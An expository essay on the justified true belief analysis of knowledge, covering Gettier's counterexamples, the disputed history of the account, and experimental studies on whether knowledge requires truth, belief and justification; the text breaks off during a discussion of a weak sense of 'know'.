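# Knowledge as justified true belief: the account, Gettier's counterexamples, and its use as an approximation

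## What the account says and where it came from

According to the justified true belief (JTB) account, a person knows something exactly when it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. In a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Edmund Gettier described two cases in which a man meets all three conditions but is right only by luck, and seems not to know. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) have since treated the account as refuted, but few have discarded it. In *Warrant* (1993), Plantinga observed that most of those Gettier convinced still thought justification was necessary for knowledge and, together with truth, nearly enough for it.

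### Analysis and counterexample

The account concerns propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case, as when Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. It doesn't cover knowing Alyssa herself, knowing a city, or knowing how to ride a bicycle. Knowing whether the shop is open counts as propositional knowledge, because anyone who knows this knows a proposition that answers the question, such as that the shop is shut.

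An analysis of knowledge completes the sentence "S knows that P if and only if ...", where S is a person and P a proposition, usually with a list of conditions. Each condition must be necessary, so that nobody knows without meeting it, and the conditions must be jointly sufficient, so that anyone who meets them all knows. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014) points out that a critic can therefore challenge an analysis with either a case of knowledge that fails a condition or a case that meets every condition but is not knowledge. For example, a brown-haired grandmother refutes the definition of a grandmother as "a grey-haired woman whose child has a child", because grey hair is not necessary. A mother without grandchildren refutes the definition "a woman who has a child", because having a child is not sufficient.

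The case can be imaginary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a proper analysis should at least be a necessary truth, so it has to hold in every possible situation, not only actual ones. If every living grandmother happened to have grey hair, the grey-hair definition would fit all the facts and still be wrong. Epistemologists therefore test analyses on invented stories, and a single story can refute an analysis if the verdict on it (the judgement about whether the person in it knows) is correct. They disagree about what else an analysis should do. Some want it to identify the components of knowledge itself, as a chemist identifies the components of a sample, and others want it to describe the structure of our concept of knowledge. Both groups accept the test by possible cases.

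### The three conditions and their variants

Gettier wrote the account out as three numbered conditions, and later philosophers have kept that form. S knows that P exactly when all three hold:

1. P must be true.
2. S must believe P.
3. S must be justified in holding that belief.

Gettier presented this as the common shape of several recent proposals and quoted two of them. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer had given his in *The Problem of Knowledge* (1956), in a passage reprinted as *Knowing as Having the Right to be Sure*. He required that the claim be true and that the person be sure of it and have the right to be sure. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm had proposed in *Perceiving* (1957) that S knows that P when S accepts P, S has adequate evidence for P, and P is true. Gettier held that his argument worked equally well against all three versions, and epistemologists have generally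 followed him in treating them as equivalent.

The wordings differ, though. Chisholm tied knowledge to evidence, while Ayer held that a person could earn the right to be sure in various ways. He thought it would be a mistake to write those ways into the definition of knowledge, just as it would be to write our actual standards of goodness into a definition of "good". Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on A.J. Ayer's "Knowing As The Right to Be Sure"*, quotes a passage in which Ayer grants this right to anyone who has taken every reasonable step towards making sure, but adds that such a person may still be in error. Gettier's argument depends on this kind of justification, now called fallible justification, which is good enough for knowledge but which a false belief could also have.

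"Believes" in the second condition means outright belief. A spectator who thinks the home team will probably win, but sees a real chance that it will lose, may well say she believes it will win, though she has confidence rather than outright belief. Outright belief is closer to having settled the question, which is why Ayer's "is sure" and Chisholm's "accepts" could pass as variants of the same condition.

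Philosophers normally read "justified" in the JTB account as requiring that a person hold the belief for good reasons, which is called doxastic justification. A person who has good reasons for a belief but does not hold it for those reasons has only propositional justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and then comes to believe that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. She has propositional justification, but her belief lacks doxastic justification. The account does not require the believer to have actually justified the belief to anyone, or even to have tried. Most people know that five plus five is ten, though they have never tried to justify it and would not know where to begin.

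Philosophers disagree more deeply about what can make a belief justified. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer, by which they usually mean what she can become aware of by reflection. Plantinga remarks that the pH of his blood is irrelevant, although it is internal to him in the bodily sense. Externalists also count facts outside the believer's awareness. Process reliabilists, for example, judge a belief by whether the process that produced it yields a high proportion of true beliefs. A cashier might pick out forged banknotes by touch and almost never be wrong, yet have no idea how she does it and never have learned how often she was right. A reliabilist would say that her belief that a particular note is forged is justified, but an internalist who looks for good reasons available to her would find little to support it.

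Even internalists disagree about what justification is. Plantinga collected definitions from his contemporaries and found that Laurence BonJour explained it as responsible conduct in forming beliefs, while Earl Conee and Richard Feldman explained it as fit with the evidence one has. The JTB account is therefore better thought of as a family of theories that share the truth and belief conditions but explain justification differently. Without choosing among them, Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, which an internalist and a reliabilist can both accept.

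### Whether the account was ever orthodoxy

Textbooks often say the account is very old. OpenStax's *Knowledge* attributes it to Plato and says it was generally accepted for over 2,000 years. McGinn, in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, makes the weaker claim that it was "the accepted theory" before Gettier's paper and that nobody doubted its conditions were sufficient. Gettier was more careful than either. He wrote of attempts "in recent years" to define knowledge, and said in a footnote that Plato "seems to be considering" such a definition at *Theaetetus* 201 and is "perhaps accepting one" at *Meno* 98.

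In the *Meno*, Socrates compares knowing the road to Larissa with merely having a true opinion about it. He then says that a true opinion becomes knowledge when its owner ties it down by working out the reason why. The *Theaetetus* is the dialogue most often cited as the source of the definition. In it, after the example of a jury that reaches a true opinion without knowing, Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is true belief with an account (*logos* in Greek). He and Socrates try out several meanings of "account", find that none works, and end by rejecting the definition.

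Defenders of the traditional story can reply that Plato uses the same formula with approval in other dialogues, so perhaps he rejected only the proposed meanings of "account" and kept the definition. Dutant (2015) sets out this reply in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, though he thinks the story is false. An account in Plato's sense is usually taken to be an explanation of why something is so, and nobody can explain why something is so unless it is so. On that reading, a false belief could not have an account. So even if Plato kept the definition, it would resemble the JTB account in form but lack the fallible justification that Gettier's cases need.

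Plantinga noticed the shortage of evidence two decades earlier. He wrote that explicit statements of the account from before 1963 are hard to find, almost as if a distinguished critic had "created a tradition in the very act of destroying it". He did not give up the story altogether, since C. I. Lewis had written in 1946 that knowledge is belief which is both true and justified, and Plantinga read Ayer's "right to be sure", from 1956, as the same idea. He also appealed to an "extensive and impressive oral tradition". That tradition is hard to check, and the two printed statements support McGinn's claim about the years just before Gettier much better than they support one about Plato's heirs.

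Published work from the earlier twentieth century suggests otherwise. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks from 1899 to 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Those that did mostly sought to define knowledge of things, not of propositions. Many philosophers of the period denied that knowledge is a kind of belief. The Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson held that someone who knows a thing does not believe it, and as late as 1949 A. D. Woozley, who disagreed, called the strict separation of knowledge from belief the "traditional view". These philosophers also read Plato as agreeing with them. Verhaegh's evidence suggests that the reading of Plato as a forerunner of the JTB account spread only from the mid-1950s, once the account itself had become popular. Nine textbooks are a small sample, but Woozley's remark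 is hard to explain if the JTB account was already orthodox.

Dutant proposes that earlier philosophers held a different view, which he calls Classical Infallibilism. On this view, a person knows something if and only if her belief bears a discernible mark of truth. A mark of truth is a property that only true beliefs can have. It is discernible if a sufficiently attentive person takes a belief of hers to have it exactly when it does. Descartes's "clear and distinct perception" is the model. Gettier's cases pose no difficulty for Classical Infallibilism, because it correctly implies that the man in them lacks knowledge, since everything he can discern is compatible with his being wrong. That would explain why philosophers read the *Theaetetus*, with its jury, for centuries without producing Gettier's objection. The weakness of Classical Infallibilism is that it leads to scepticism, since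 very few beliefs carry such a mark.

According to Dutant, the JTB account appeared when philosophers after the Second World War refused to accept that consequence. He dates the change to a 1952 paper by Norman Malcolm. Malcolm imagined someone who says that a gorge will not be dry because she saw water flowing in it that morning. If there is water, we say she knew, but if the gorge has since dried up, we say she only believed it, although her evidence was the same. So grounds that don't guarantee truth can be enough for knowledge when the belief is true. Chisholm and Ayer followed, and on this dating the account lasted eleven years before Gettier's counterexamples. Verhaegh's evidence puts its start a little earlier. Ayer had already proposed defining knowledge as true belief with good evidence in a 1947 lecture, and by 1952 Gilbert Ryle could speak of "quite a vogue" for such definitions.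 Gettier had been a graduate student at Cornell, where Malcolm taught, and named Malcolm as the dominant influence on his development.

Dutant's negative claim is better supported than his positive one. He suggests that virtually every Western philosopher before 1950 was a Classical Infallibilist, but concedes that Frank Ramsey is an indisputable exception. In writings published in 1931, after his death, Ramsey treated merely reliable inference as a source of knowledge. The fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan may be another exception. On one reading, he defined knowledge as firm assent to a truth on evidence that a miracle could make misleading, which Dutant allows would be a version of the JTB account. Kant defined knowledge as assent on grounds that are both subjectively and objectively sufficient, and scholars dispute whether such grounds can support a falsehood. Maria Rosa Antognazza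 and Robert Pasnau also reject the textbook story but offer different histories. Antognazza holds that the tradition took knowledge to be a direct grasp of fact, incompatible with belief. Pasnau holds that most earlier philosophers were describing an ideal for inquiry and had little interest in defining ordinary knowledge.

In 1948, fifteen years before Gettier, Bertrand Russell called an analysis of the same form "traditional". This is the most awkward fact for the critics, and Dutant leaves it to a footnote. Woozley used the word for the opposite view a year after Russell, so the two British philosophers evidently disagreed about what the tradition was. The label settled later. Ryle's encyclopedia entry of 1960 still gave the traditional view as the claim that knowledge is an infallible state of mind, while Anthony Quinton's entry of 1967 gave it as the JTB account, refuted by Gettier.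 Chisholm called the account "common" in 1966 and "traditional" in 1977. In *More on knowledge before Gettier*, Le Morvan (2024) treats the case against the story as already made and asks when anyone first told it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the account's wide acceptance as "a bit of a convenient fiction" and adds that it was stated mostly by its attackers. The second claim is too strong, since Ayer and Chisholm put their versions forward as true. The evidence supports little more than that the account was a fashionable proposal among English-speaking philosophers for about fifteen years before 1963. This history doesn't settle whether the account is correct, and Dutant agrees with the textbooks that Gettier refuted it. But a defender can't argue that so many philosophers could hardly have been wrong for 2,000 years, because the evidence doesn't show that they held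 the account for that long.

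## Why knowledge must be true and must be believed

Gettier argued that the JTB account counts some beliefs as knowledge when they are not. Critics of its truth and belief conditions argue that it also excludes some knowledge, because a person can know something that is false or something she does not believe. Few philosophers accept this, and most of those who think Gettier refuted the account still hold that knowledge requires both truth and belief. They are confident of this largely because of how people use the word "know", which several philosophers have studied in experiments since about 2010.

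### The argument for truth

Brian Barnett's textbook chapter *The Analysis of Knowledge* uses a trivia game to argue for the truth condition. A player claims to know an answer, the answer turns out to be wrong, and her friend says that she didn't know it after all. The remark is natural because a false belief isn't knowledge. Teachers rely on the same connection between knowledge and truth when they test what pupils know by marking their answers right or wrong.

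Other habits of speech also suggest that knowledge must be true. "She believes it, but it is false" is an ordinary report of a mistake, while "She knows it, but it is false" sounds like a contradiction. In *‘Knows’ Entails Truth*, Hannon adds that it makes no sense to say that I know Jess is at home while you know she is at the office. People who find out that they were wrong also tend to withdraw their claim to have known. Philosophers call knowledge "factive", meaning that nobody can know something false.

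The truth condition requires a proposition to be true, whether or not anyone has established it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never looks at. It may be true that the coin landed heads, even if nobody will ever be able to tell. A false proposition can also pass for established. Before the 1980s, people generally believed that stress caused ulcers, but researchers then found that the cause was a bacterial infection. On the JTB account, a doctor in 1975 did not know that stress caused ulcers, however good her reasons were, and she had no way of discovering that she didn't know. The account needs a separate truth condition because it allows justified beliefs to be false; otherwise, the justification condition would already guarantee truth.

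### Hazlett on the word "know"

People sometimes say that someone knew something false. Many expected Hillary Clinton to win the 2016 American presidential election, and afterwards a person could naturally have said that everyone knew she would win, until she lost. Allan Hazlett built an argument on such talk in *The Myth of Factive Verbs* (2010). His main example, adapted from a magazine article, is that everyone knew that stress caused ulcers before two Australian doctors proved otherwise. Another comes from the film *Titanic*, where a character says that everything the ship's captain knows is wrong.

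Hazlett observes that most people don't find these sentences improper, and argues that the simplest explanation is that they are true. If so, "S knows that P" can be true when P is false, although on his view S must still believe P and have some warrant for it (roughly, the belief must have come from a reliable source or be true).

Hazlett then has to explain why a listener who hears "S knows that P" nearly always concludes that P. He uses the philosopher Paul Grice's idea of conversational implicature, which is something a speaker gets across without strictly saying it. A local who tells a driver that there is a petrol station round the corner implies that it is open, but what he says would still be true if it were shut. Suppose one police officer asks another whether the FBI has any information about a bomb, and the second replies, "They know the bomb was homemade." The question was about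 the bomb, so the FBI's belief matters only as evidence about it. The second officer therefore implies that the bomb was homemade, but on Hazlett's view she doesn't strictly say so.

Hazlett added a further argument in *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge*. Someone who says that a neighbour knows the match has started, or that she doesn't know it, normally takes for granted that it has started. Yet the denial can be true when the match hasn't started. So the fact that speakers take P for granted when they talk about knowing it does not show that knowing it requires P to be true. However, "She doesn't know that it has started, because it hasn't" is good English, while "She knows that it has started, but it hasn't" is not. The traditional view predicts this difference, but Hazlett has to explain it another way.

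Hazlett's critics have offered several readings of the ulcer sentence that don't support the idea that people can know something false. Turri (2011), in *Mythology of the Factive*, suggests that it could mean that some people knew that stress caused some ulcers, which may be true, but a reader of the magazine would not have taken it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most epistemologists would treat the Clinton sentence as a kind of exaggeration. Hazlett replies that loose talk is usually close to the truth, as when someone says it is half past two at 2:29, and that nobody in 1975 was close to knowing that stress causes ulcers. Hannon agrees with him about this.

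Hannon prefers Richard Holton's explanation, which Holton called protagonist projection. Speakers sometimes describe a situation in the words a person in it would have used, including that person's mistakes. A speaker can say that a man gave a woman a ring studded with diamonds that turned out to be glass, and nobody concludes that diamonds can be made of glass. Similarly, "everyone knew" reports how things seemed to people at the time.

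Buckwalter (2014) tested this explanation in *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection* with five experiments in which participants chose between paraphrases of such sentences. For the ulcer sentence, they chose between "Everyone thought they knew" and "Everyone really did know", and a large majority chose the first. Buckwalter concluded that speakers do not mean these uses of "know" literally.

Hazlett is not persuaded, because he suspects that people took the question to be about ulcers and picked the answer that showed they had understood the science. He also notes that when Buckwalter asked about a sentence in which pupils "learned" something false at school, people divided about equally between "thought they learned" and "really learned". That result counts against the view that all verbs of this family require truth, but it gives less support to Hazlett's claim about "know". If the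 form of the question led people to choose the sceptical paraphrase, it should have done so in both cases, and Hazlett admits that he cannot explain the difference.

Turri's best objection uses a variant of the bomb example in which the two speakers are terrorist moles. They made the bomb in a sophisticated laboratory and planted evidence that it was homemade, and each knows that the other knows this. One asks what the FBI has learned, and the other answers, "They know the bomb was homemade." The answer seems false. On Hazlett's theory it could well be true, since the FBI has a warranted belief. The answer can't mislead a listener who built the bomb, and it is relevant, because this time the question is about what the FBI thinks. On the traditional view, the answer is false simply because the bomb wasn't homemade.

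Even if Hazlett is right, the JTB account's truth condition could still be correct. As Hannon explains, Hazlett denies that the word "knows" applies only to truths, but he doesn't deny that knowledge requires truth. The account's defenders could, however, no longer support the truth condition by pointing out how odd it is to say that someone knows a falsehood. Hazlett also thinks that epistemologists who want a truth condition should stop consulting ordinary usage altogether. That would cast doubt on verdicts about Gettier's stories too, since people give those verdicts with the ordinary word. Turri thinks this goes too far, because the everyday concept might differ from the philosopher's only over truth and still be a good guide to everything else. Epistemologists could also switch to the phrase "knows it is true that", which people don't apply to falsehoods. People may say that the ancients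 knew the earth was flat, but they don't say that the ancients knew it was true that the earth was flat.

### Knowing an approximation

A different challenge comes from answers that are false but close to the truth. Engineers work with rounded figures, and schoolchildren learn that pi is 3.14. These figures are strictly false, yet it seems harsh to deny that people who use them successfully have knowledge. Buckwalter and Turri, in *Knowledge, Adequacy, and Approximate Truth*, propose that knowledge requires only an adequate representation, one close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand. They point out that earlier experiments supporting the truth condition compared true beliefs with plainly false ones, such as the belief that a fake stone is a diamond, but never with approximately true ones.

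In Buckwalter and Turri's first experiment, 829 American adults each read one of five stories. In one story, an engineer named Drew has to fit a structure to an existing foundation that is 9,910 inches long. Buckwalter and Turri varied whether Drew used the correct length or 9,905 inches, and whether he needed it to the exact inch or within ten inches. Participants then rated their agreement that Drew knows the length of the foundation, on a scale from 1 to 7 with a neutral midpoint of 4. Across the five stories, the average rating was above 6 when the answer was correct, 3.35 when it was wrong and the task required precision, and 4.41 when it was wrong but close enough. So people leaned slightly towards attributing knowledge when the answer was false but good enough, even though they tended to agree that it was technically false.

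The second experiment tested whether people were merely taking the character's point of view, which is called protagonist projection. A new group of 405 people read about the cost of a ticket and chose whether Drew "knows" or "only thinks he knows" the cost. When his answer was correct, about nine in ten chose "knows". When it was false but adequate, 62% did, compared with 35% when it was false and inadequate. Since participants could have chosen "only thinks he knows", protagonist projection doesn't explain the 62%.

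A defender of the truth condition has a better reply, based on the question Buckwalter and Turri asked. Participants judged whether Drew knew *the length* of the foundation, not whether he knew *that it was 9,905 inches long*. A person knows the length if she knows a proposition that says how long the foundation is, precisely enough for the situation. Drew may well know that it is about 9,905 inches long, or that it is within ten inches of that figure. Both propositions are true, and either is precise enough when ten inches don't matter. On this reading, we would expect the same results even if no one can know a falsehood. Buckwalter and Turri themselves say that future research should ask about knowing that a ticket costs a particular amount, which is the kind of knowledge the JTB account is about.

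They also consider whether people attributed knowledge because the stories stated an acceptable margin of error. They think this is unlikely, because the stated margin should then also have led people to call the answers true. But a stated margin could easily affect whether someone counts as knowing the length without affecting whether a particular figure is exactly right, so the reply is weaker than it looks.

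If their view is correct, it would do more damage to the JTB account than Hazlett's would. The truth condition would have to become something like "P is true, or close enough to the truth for present purposes". Whether a person knew something could then depend on what she needed it for, so a carpenter and an aircraft engineer with the same belief and the same evidence might differ in knowledge. Buckwalter and Turri also suggest a more radical possibility, that the concept of knowledge works by resemblance to typical examples. Truth would be typical of knowledge as flight is typical of birds, and knowing an approximation would be an atypical case of knowledge, as an ostrich is an atypical bird. There would then be no list of necessary and sufficient conditions to find, and the project of analysis would be mistaken. They offer this as a hypothesis and say that their experiments do not settle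 the question.

### The argument for belief

Barnett argues by elimination that knowledge requires belief. A person doesn't know a truth she has never thought of. If she has considered it and formed no opinion, she doesn't know it either, and if asked, she will naturally say "I don't know". She also doesn't know it if she has decided it is false. So she can know only the truths she believes.

Knowledge requires belief, though some everyday remarks seem to suggest otherwise. When a man called Walter comes home, sees that his house has burned down and says, "I don't believe it", he means that he finds it hard to accept. If he really didn't believe it, we couldn't explain why he telephones the insurance company. People also say "I don't believe it, I know it", which Barnett compares with "She's not good at maths, she's great". Someone who is great at maths is also good at it, and the speaker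 means only that "good" is too weak a word. If "believe" is too weak in the same way, the remark need not support the older view, held by Cook Wilson and others, that knowledge excludes belief.

Colin Radford's 1966 example is harder to dismiss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Albert takes a quiz on English history, a subject he thinks he knows nothing about. He takes himself to be guessing, but he gets many of the answers right, including that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Radford claimed that Albert knew this date, because so many correct answers can't be luck and show that he once learned these dates and never forgot them. He also claimed that Albert did not believe Elizabeth died in 1603, because he had no confidence in the answer and regarded it as a guess.

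Anyone who accepts both claims must reject the belief condition. The example also exposes a gap in Barnett's argument by elimination. Albert has considered the question and formed no settled opinion. Barnett assumes that such a person never knows the answer, but Radford denies this.

Most defenders of the belief condition have replied that Albert doesn't know. He can give no reason for preferring 1603 to 1602, so perhaps his answer is unjustified. This reply is easier for an internalist to make than for a reliabilist, who could say that Albert's memory is working well even though he can't tell that it is. D. M. Armstrong more cautiously said that the case wasn't clear enough to test a theory. Radford answered that perhaps it was clear, and he suspected that philosophers failed to see this because they had learned the justified true belief account from a narrow range of examples. The discussion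 faded in the 1970s without either side persuading the other.

### Testing Radford's case

If Radford was right about why philosophers disagreed with him, people with no training in philosophy should be more likely to agree with him. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) tested this in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* by giving passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison a short questionnaire. It drew on five stories about people whose minds are in some way divided. Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death, but she panics at the end of an exam and writes 1603, thinking she is guessing. Juliet, a professor, has seen good evidence that her athletic students are as capable as the others and says so sincerely, but she still treats them as less intelligent. Jamie has just watched a horror film in which aliens fly out of taps, and she screams when her friend turns one on.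 Ben has read that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly drives towards it. Tim has overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair but insists that she isn't.

Each participant read one story and was asked either whether the character knew the relevant fact or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

| Character and fact | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
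|---|---|---|
| Kate: Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Juliet: athletes are as capable as other students | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie: only water will come out of the tap | 83% | 30% |
| Ben: the bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Tim: his wife is cheating on him | 87% | 67% |
| All five stories | 77% | 41% |

The gap is statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie. It runs in the same direction for Ben and Tim, but is not significant. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also checked some less interesting explanations. One is that people might avoid saying that someone believes something when they could make the stronger claim that she knows it. If so, they should have been more willing to say that Kate believed her answer when it was wrong, but when she wrote 1613, only 27% said that she believed it.

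Another check gives Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel less support. When they asked what Kate *thought*, 77% said she thought that Elizabeth died in 1603, about twice as many as said she believed it. Philosophers usually treat the two words as equivalent. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that people took "thought" to mean something like "guessed", and they report that Mark Phelan found only 50% when he repeated the experiment. Still, a result that depends so heavily on the choice between two near-synonyms is weak evidence about the state of mind that the JTB account requires. In Juliet's and Jamie's cases, the two words gave similar results.

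Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel want defenders of the belief condition to argue for it rather than wait for a counterexample that everyone accepts. They do not claim that a survey can refute it. They also sketch an alternative, taken from Gilbert Ryle, on which knowing something is a capacity to get it right and believing it is a tendency to think and act accordingly. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Ben is able to recall that the bridge is closed even though he tends to forget it. On this account, all five characters clearly know but are borderline cases of belief, which would explain why Armstrong found Radford's case unclear.

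### Belief that a person can't call to mind

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, accept that Kate knows, but they argue that she also believes. They distinguish occurrent belief, which is consciously endorsing a thought, from dispositional belief, which is having the information available in one's mind to endorse, even when not thinking about it. Knowledge can't require occurrent belief, because people still know that seven plus five is twelve while they are asleep. So the JTB account must be about dispositional belief.

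Rose and Schaffer argue that Kate still has this even though she can't recall the date during the exam, because something can interfere with a disposition without removing it. A fragile glass remains fragile when careful packing stops it from breaking. Kate stored the date in memory when she studied, and it presumably led her to write 1603. Her panic stops her from recalling the date, just as the packing stops the glass from breaking. The same reply could be made about Albert, if his answers come from what he once learned.

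Rose and Schaffer first repeated the original experiment and asked each person both questions about Kate. Of 35 people, 18 said she knew but did not believe, which strengthened the challenge. They then changed the belief question to explain that Kate would count as believing if the date was still stored in her memory, even if she could not recall it just then. With this wording, 61% said she both knew and believed, and 20% said she knew without believing. Jamie's story gave nearly the same result, with 63% saying Jamie both knew and believed.

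The new wording may have told people what to say, since someone who has just said that Kate knows the date can hardly deny that she holds the information in her mind. Rose and Schaffer therefore tried a subtler method that kept the original question about Kate. They added a classmate, Dave, who had studied with Kate and was sleeping through the exam, and first asked whether Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603. 83% said he did. Asked next about Kate, 47% said that she both knew and believed, and 19% said that she knew without believing. In a version of Jamie's story with a sleeping friend, the figures were 54% and 24%. The second method is more convincing, because reminding people that sleepers have beliefs was enough to change the pattern. But about a fifth of participants still said that the character knew without believing, and if they are right, knowledge does not require belief.

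Juliet needs a different treatment, since nothing temporary is blocking her belief. Rose and Schaffer suspected that people said she knew the truth about her students because they wanted to blame her for her prejudice. They wrote a new story in which Juliet is merely absent-minded. She thinks it is Saturday, but it is Wednesday, and she drives to work and teaches her Wednesday class. In this version 28% of people attributed knowledge without belief, compared with 62% when Rose and Schaffer repeated the prejudice story. The drop could also have a non-moral cause, because the prejudiced Juliet affirms the truth and acts against it, while the absent-minded Juliet consciously thinks something false and acts on the truth. Rose and Schaffer also concede that philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether moral disapproval distorts judgements about knowledge or properly belongs in them. If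 it belongs in them, they say, the prejudiced professor may be a new kind of counterexample.

In a later paper, *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013), Murray, Sytsma and Livengood reported four more studies and concluded that philosophers should stop treating the belief condition as the default. Rose and Schaffer's reply is still the better explanation of the Kate and Jamie cases, since it explains both the original answers and why they changed. But it creates a problem for Ayer's version of the account, which required the knower to be sure. Kate is not sure of anything when she writes 1603, so if she knows the date, Ayer's version is false, even though a version that requires only dispositional belief may be true. Defenders who adopt the dispositional version can no longer treat "is sure" and "believes" as interchangeable.

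If the challenge succeeded completely, belief would not be necessary for knowledge, and the JTB account would be too strict as well as too generous. For internalists, justification might also turn out to be unnecessary, since Kate and Albert are not aware of any reason that supports their answers. A philosopher could try to repair the account by replacing belief with something weaker, such as having the information stored and available to guide action. That would not help with Gettier's cases, because the man in them believes the proposition without hesitation.

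## Why true belief is not enough: the justification condition

A belief can be true by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of William, who tosses a coin and is confident, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, so his belief was true, but he didn't know how the coin would land. So true belief is not enough for knowledge. The JTB account rules out William's belief as knowledge by requiring justification, which he lacks.

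### Plato's jury and the road to Larissa

The coin toss shows that knowledge requires more than true belief, but not what else it requires. Two examples in Plato give a better idea of what justification must do.

In the *Theaetetus* (201), Socrates describes jurors whom a skilled speaker persuades of something true in the short time the court allows. He says they reach the right verdict without knowledge. Unlike William, they have some basis for their belief, namely the speech, but a good enough speaker could have persuaded them of a false story just as easily. To know, they would need grounds that favour the true story over the false one. Socrates also says that only an eyewitness could know what happened. This demand is much stricter, since it would mean that no one could learn about a crime from honest witnesses, and modern philosophers who use the example generally drop it.

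In the *Meno* (97–98), a traveller who has a correct opinion about the road to Larissa but doesn't know the way arrives just as successfully as one who does. Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, points out that Socrates uses the example to challenge the assumption that knowledge is more useful than true opinion. Socrates then compares true opinions to the statues of the mythical sculptor Daedalus, which were so lifelike that they ran away unless tied down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* interprets this to mean that a traveller who knows the way is less likely to lose confidence when the road at first seems to go in the wrong direction.

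On this view, justification has to keep a true belief in place, which is different from making it likely to be true. But stubbornness can also keep a belief in place, and a forgetful person can lose a well-supported one. So stability is probably a common effect of justification rather than what justification is.

### Sartwell's case for true belief

The American philosopher Crispin Sartwell argued in two papers (1991 and 1992) that knowledge is simply true belief. His first answer to the lucky-guess argument was that guesses are not beliefs. A man who picks a horse by putting his finger on the racing form with his eyes closed may hope it will win, but he doesn't believe it will. In *Is Justification Necessary for Knowledge?* (2014), Sackris and Beebe tested this claim on 98 students, using the racing story and two similar ones. About 62% of the answers were on the side of denying that the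 guesser believed he or she would win.

This answer doesn't help with William, who is confident. Sartwell mostly accepted that people who really do believe a truth on a bad basis know it. One of his examples is a psychiatric patient who believes that two plus two is four because voices in her head told her so. He held that we can ask "How do you know?" to check whether a claim is true, or to find out how far to trust the speaker on other matters. The patient's answer shows that she is a bad source of information, but on his view she still knows that two plus two is four.

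Sartwell's main argument concerned the purpose of inquiry, and he developed it most fully in the 1992 paper. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Knowledge is the goal of inquiry into a particular question.
2. Truth is at least part of that goal, and justification is merely a means of reaching the truth.
3. If something is merely a means of reaching part of a goal, it does not belong in the description of the goal.
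4. So justification is not part of knowledge.

Pierre Le Morvan objected in 2002 that a means can also be part of an end. Some philosophers have thought, for example, that pleasure is both a means to happiness and a part of it. If justification is likewise both a means to knowledge and a part of it, Sartwell cannot call it a mere means without assuming his conclusion. Hofmann (2005), in *Epistemic Means and Ends*, replies that Sartwell's second premise is about justification and *truth*. Having good evidence that it is raining is not part of what makes that true, so Sartwell can call justification a mere means to truth without assuming anything about knowledge.

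Hofmann's reply saves the second premise but not the first. Kelp (2007), in *A Minimalist Approach to Epistemology*, asks why anyone who thinks knowledge requires justification should agree both that knowledge is the goal of inquiry and that justification is only a means to that goal. Perhaps we inquire to have true beliefs, and knowledge is something more. Sartwell feared that "knowledge" would then be an unimportant technical term. But Kelp compares knowledge to health insurance, which matters to people even though they want it for the sake of other things.

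Sartwell also considered whether justification is valuable in itself. If it is, inquiry has two goals, truth and justification, and a person might achieve one without the other. He concluded that knowledge would then be an incoherent notion. Aikin (2010), in *‘Knowledge is True Belief’ Rebutted*, answers that being a good sport requires both playing well and playing by the rules. These can conflict, but that only makes good sports rarer. Likewise, it does not follow from inquiry having two goals that knowledge is incoherent.

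Sartwell's view also makes it hard to be modest about one's own beliefs. If knowledge is just true belief, someone who is aware that she believes the meeting is on Tuesday should conclude that she knows it, because she takes the belief to be true. She could never sensibly say, "I believe it's on Tuesday, but I don't know." William Lycan raised a version of this problem in 1994, and Aikin refined it. Sackris and Beebe reply that philosophers put forward controversial claims all the time, and so already present themselves as knowing them. That may be true of what philosophers assert, but people also hold many beliefs they wouldn't claim to know.

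Richard Foley tried to do without justification in a less extreme way. He proposed that a person knows something when she believes it truly and has no important gap in her true beliefs about related matters. On this view, William lacks knowledge because he has no true beliefs about how the coin is spinning. Foley imagined Sally, whose beliefs about the universe are as accurate and complete as a human being's can be. He argued that she surely knows how cells age, even if she acquired her beliefs in some freakish way. Kelp responds with the case of Kelly, a gambler who tosses a coin to decide whether each proposition is true. By an incredible coincidence, the coin is always right. Kelly's beliefs end up as accurate and complete as Sally's, but they look like a long series of lucky guesses. Foley said little about how Sally came by her beliefs, and Kelp suspects that readers who credit her with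 knowledge are imagining that she tested them along the way.

### A weak sense of "know"

A more cautious proposal is that "know" has two senses, one of which means only "truly believe". John Hawthorne gave the standard example in 2002. Suppose someone asks how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. We would naturally count everyone who has the information, without asking where they got it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the case of a surprise party for Eugene. If a friend asks whether Eugene knows about it, "yes" seems the right answer as long as he believes there will be a party, whatever his reasons.

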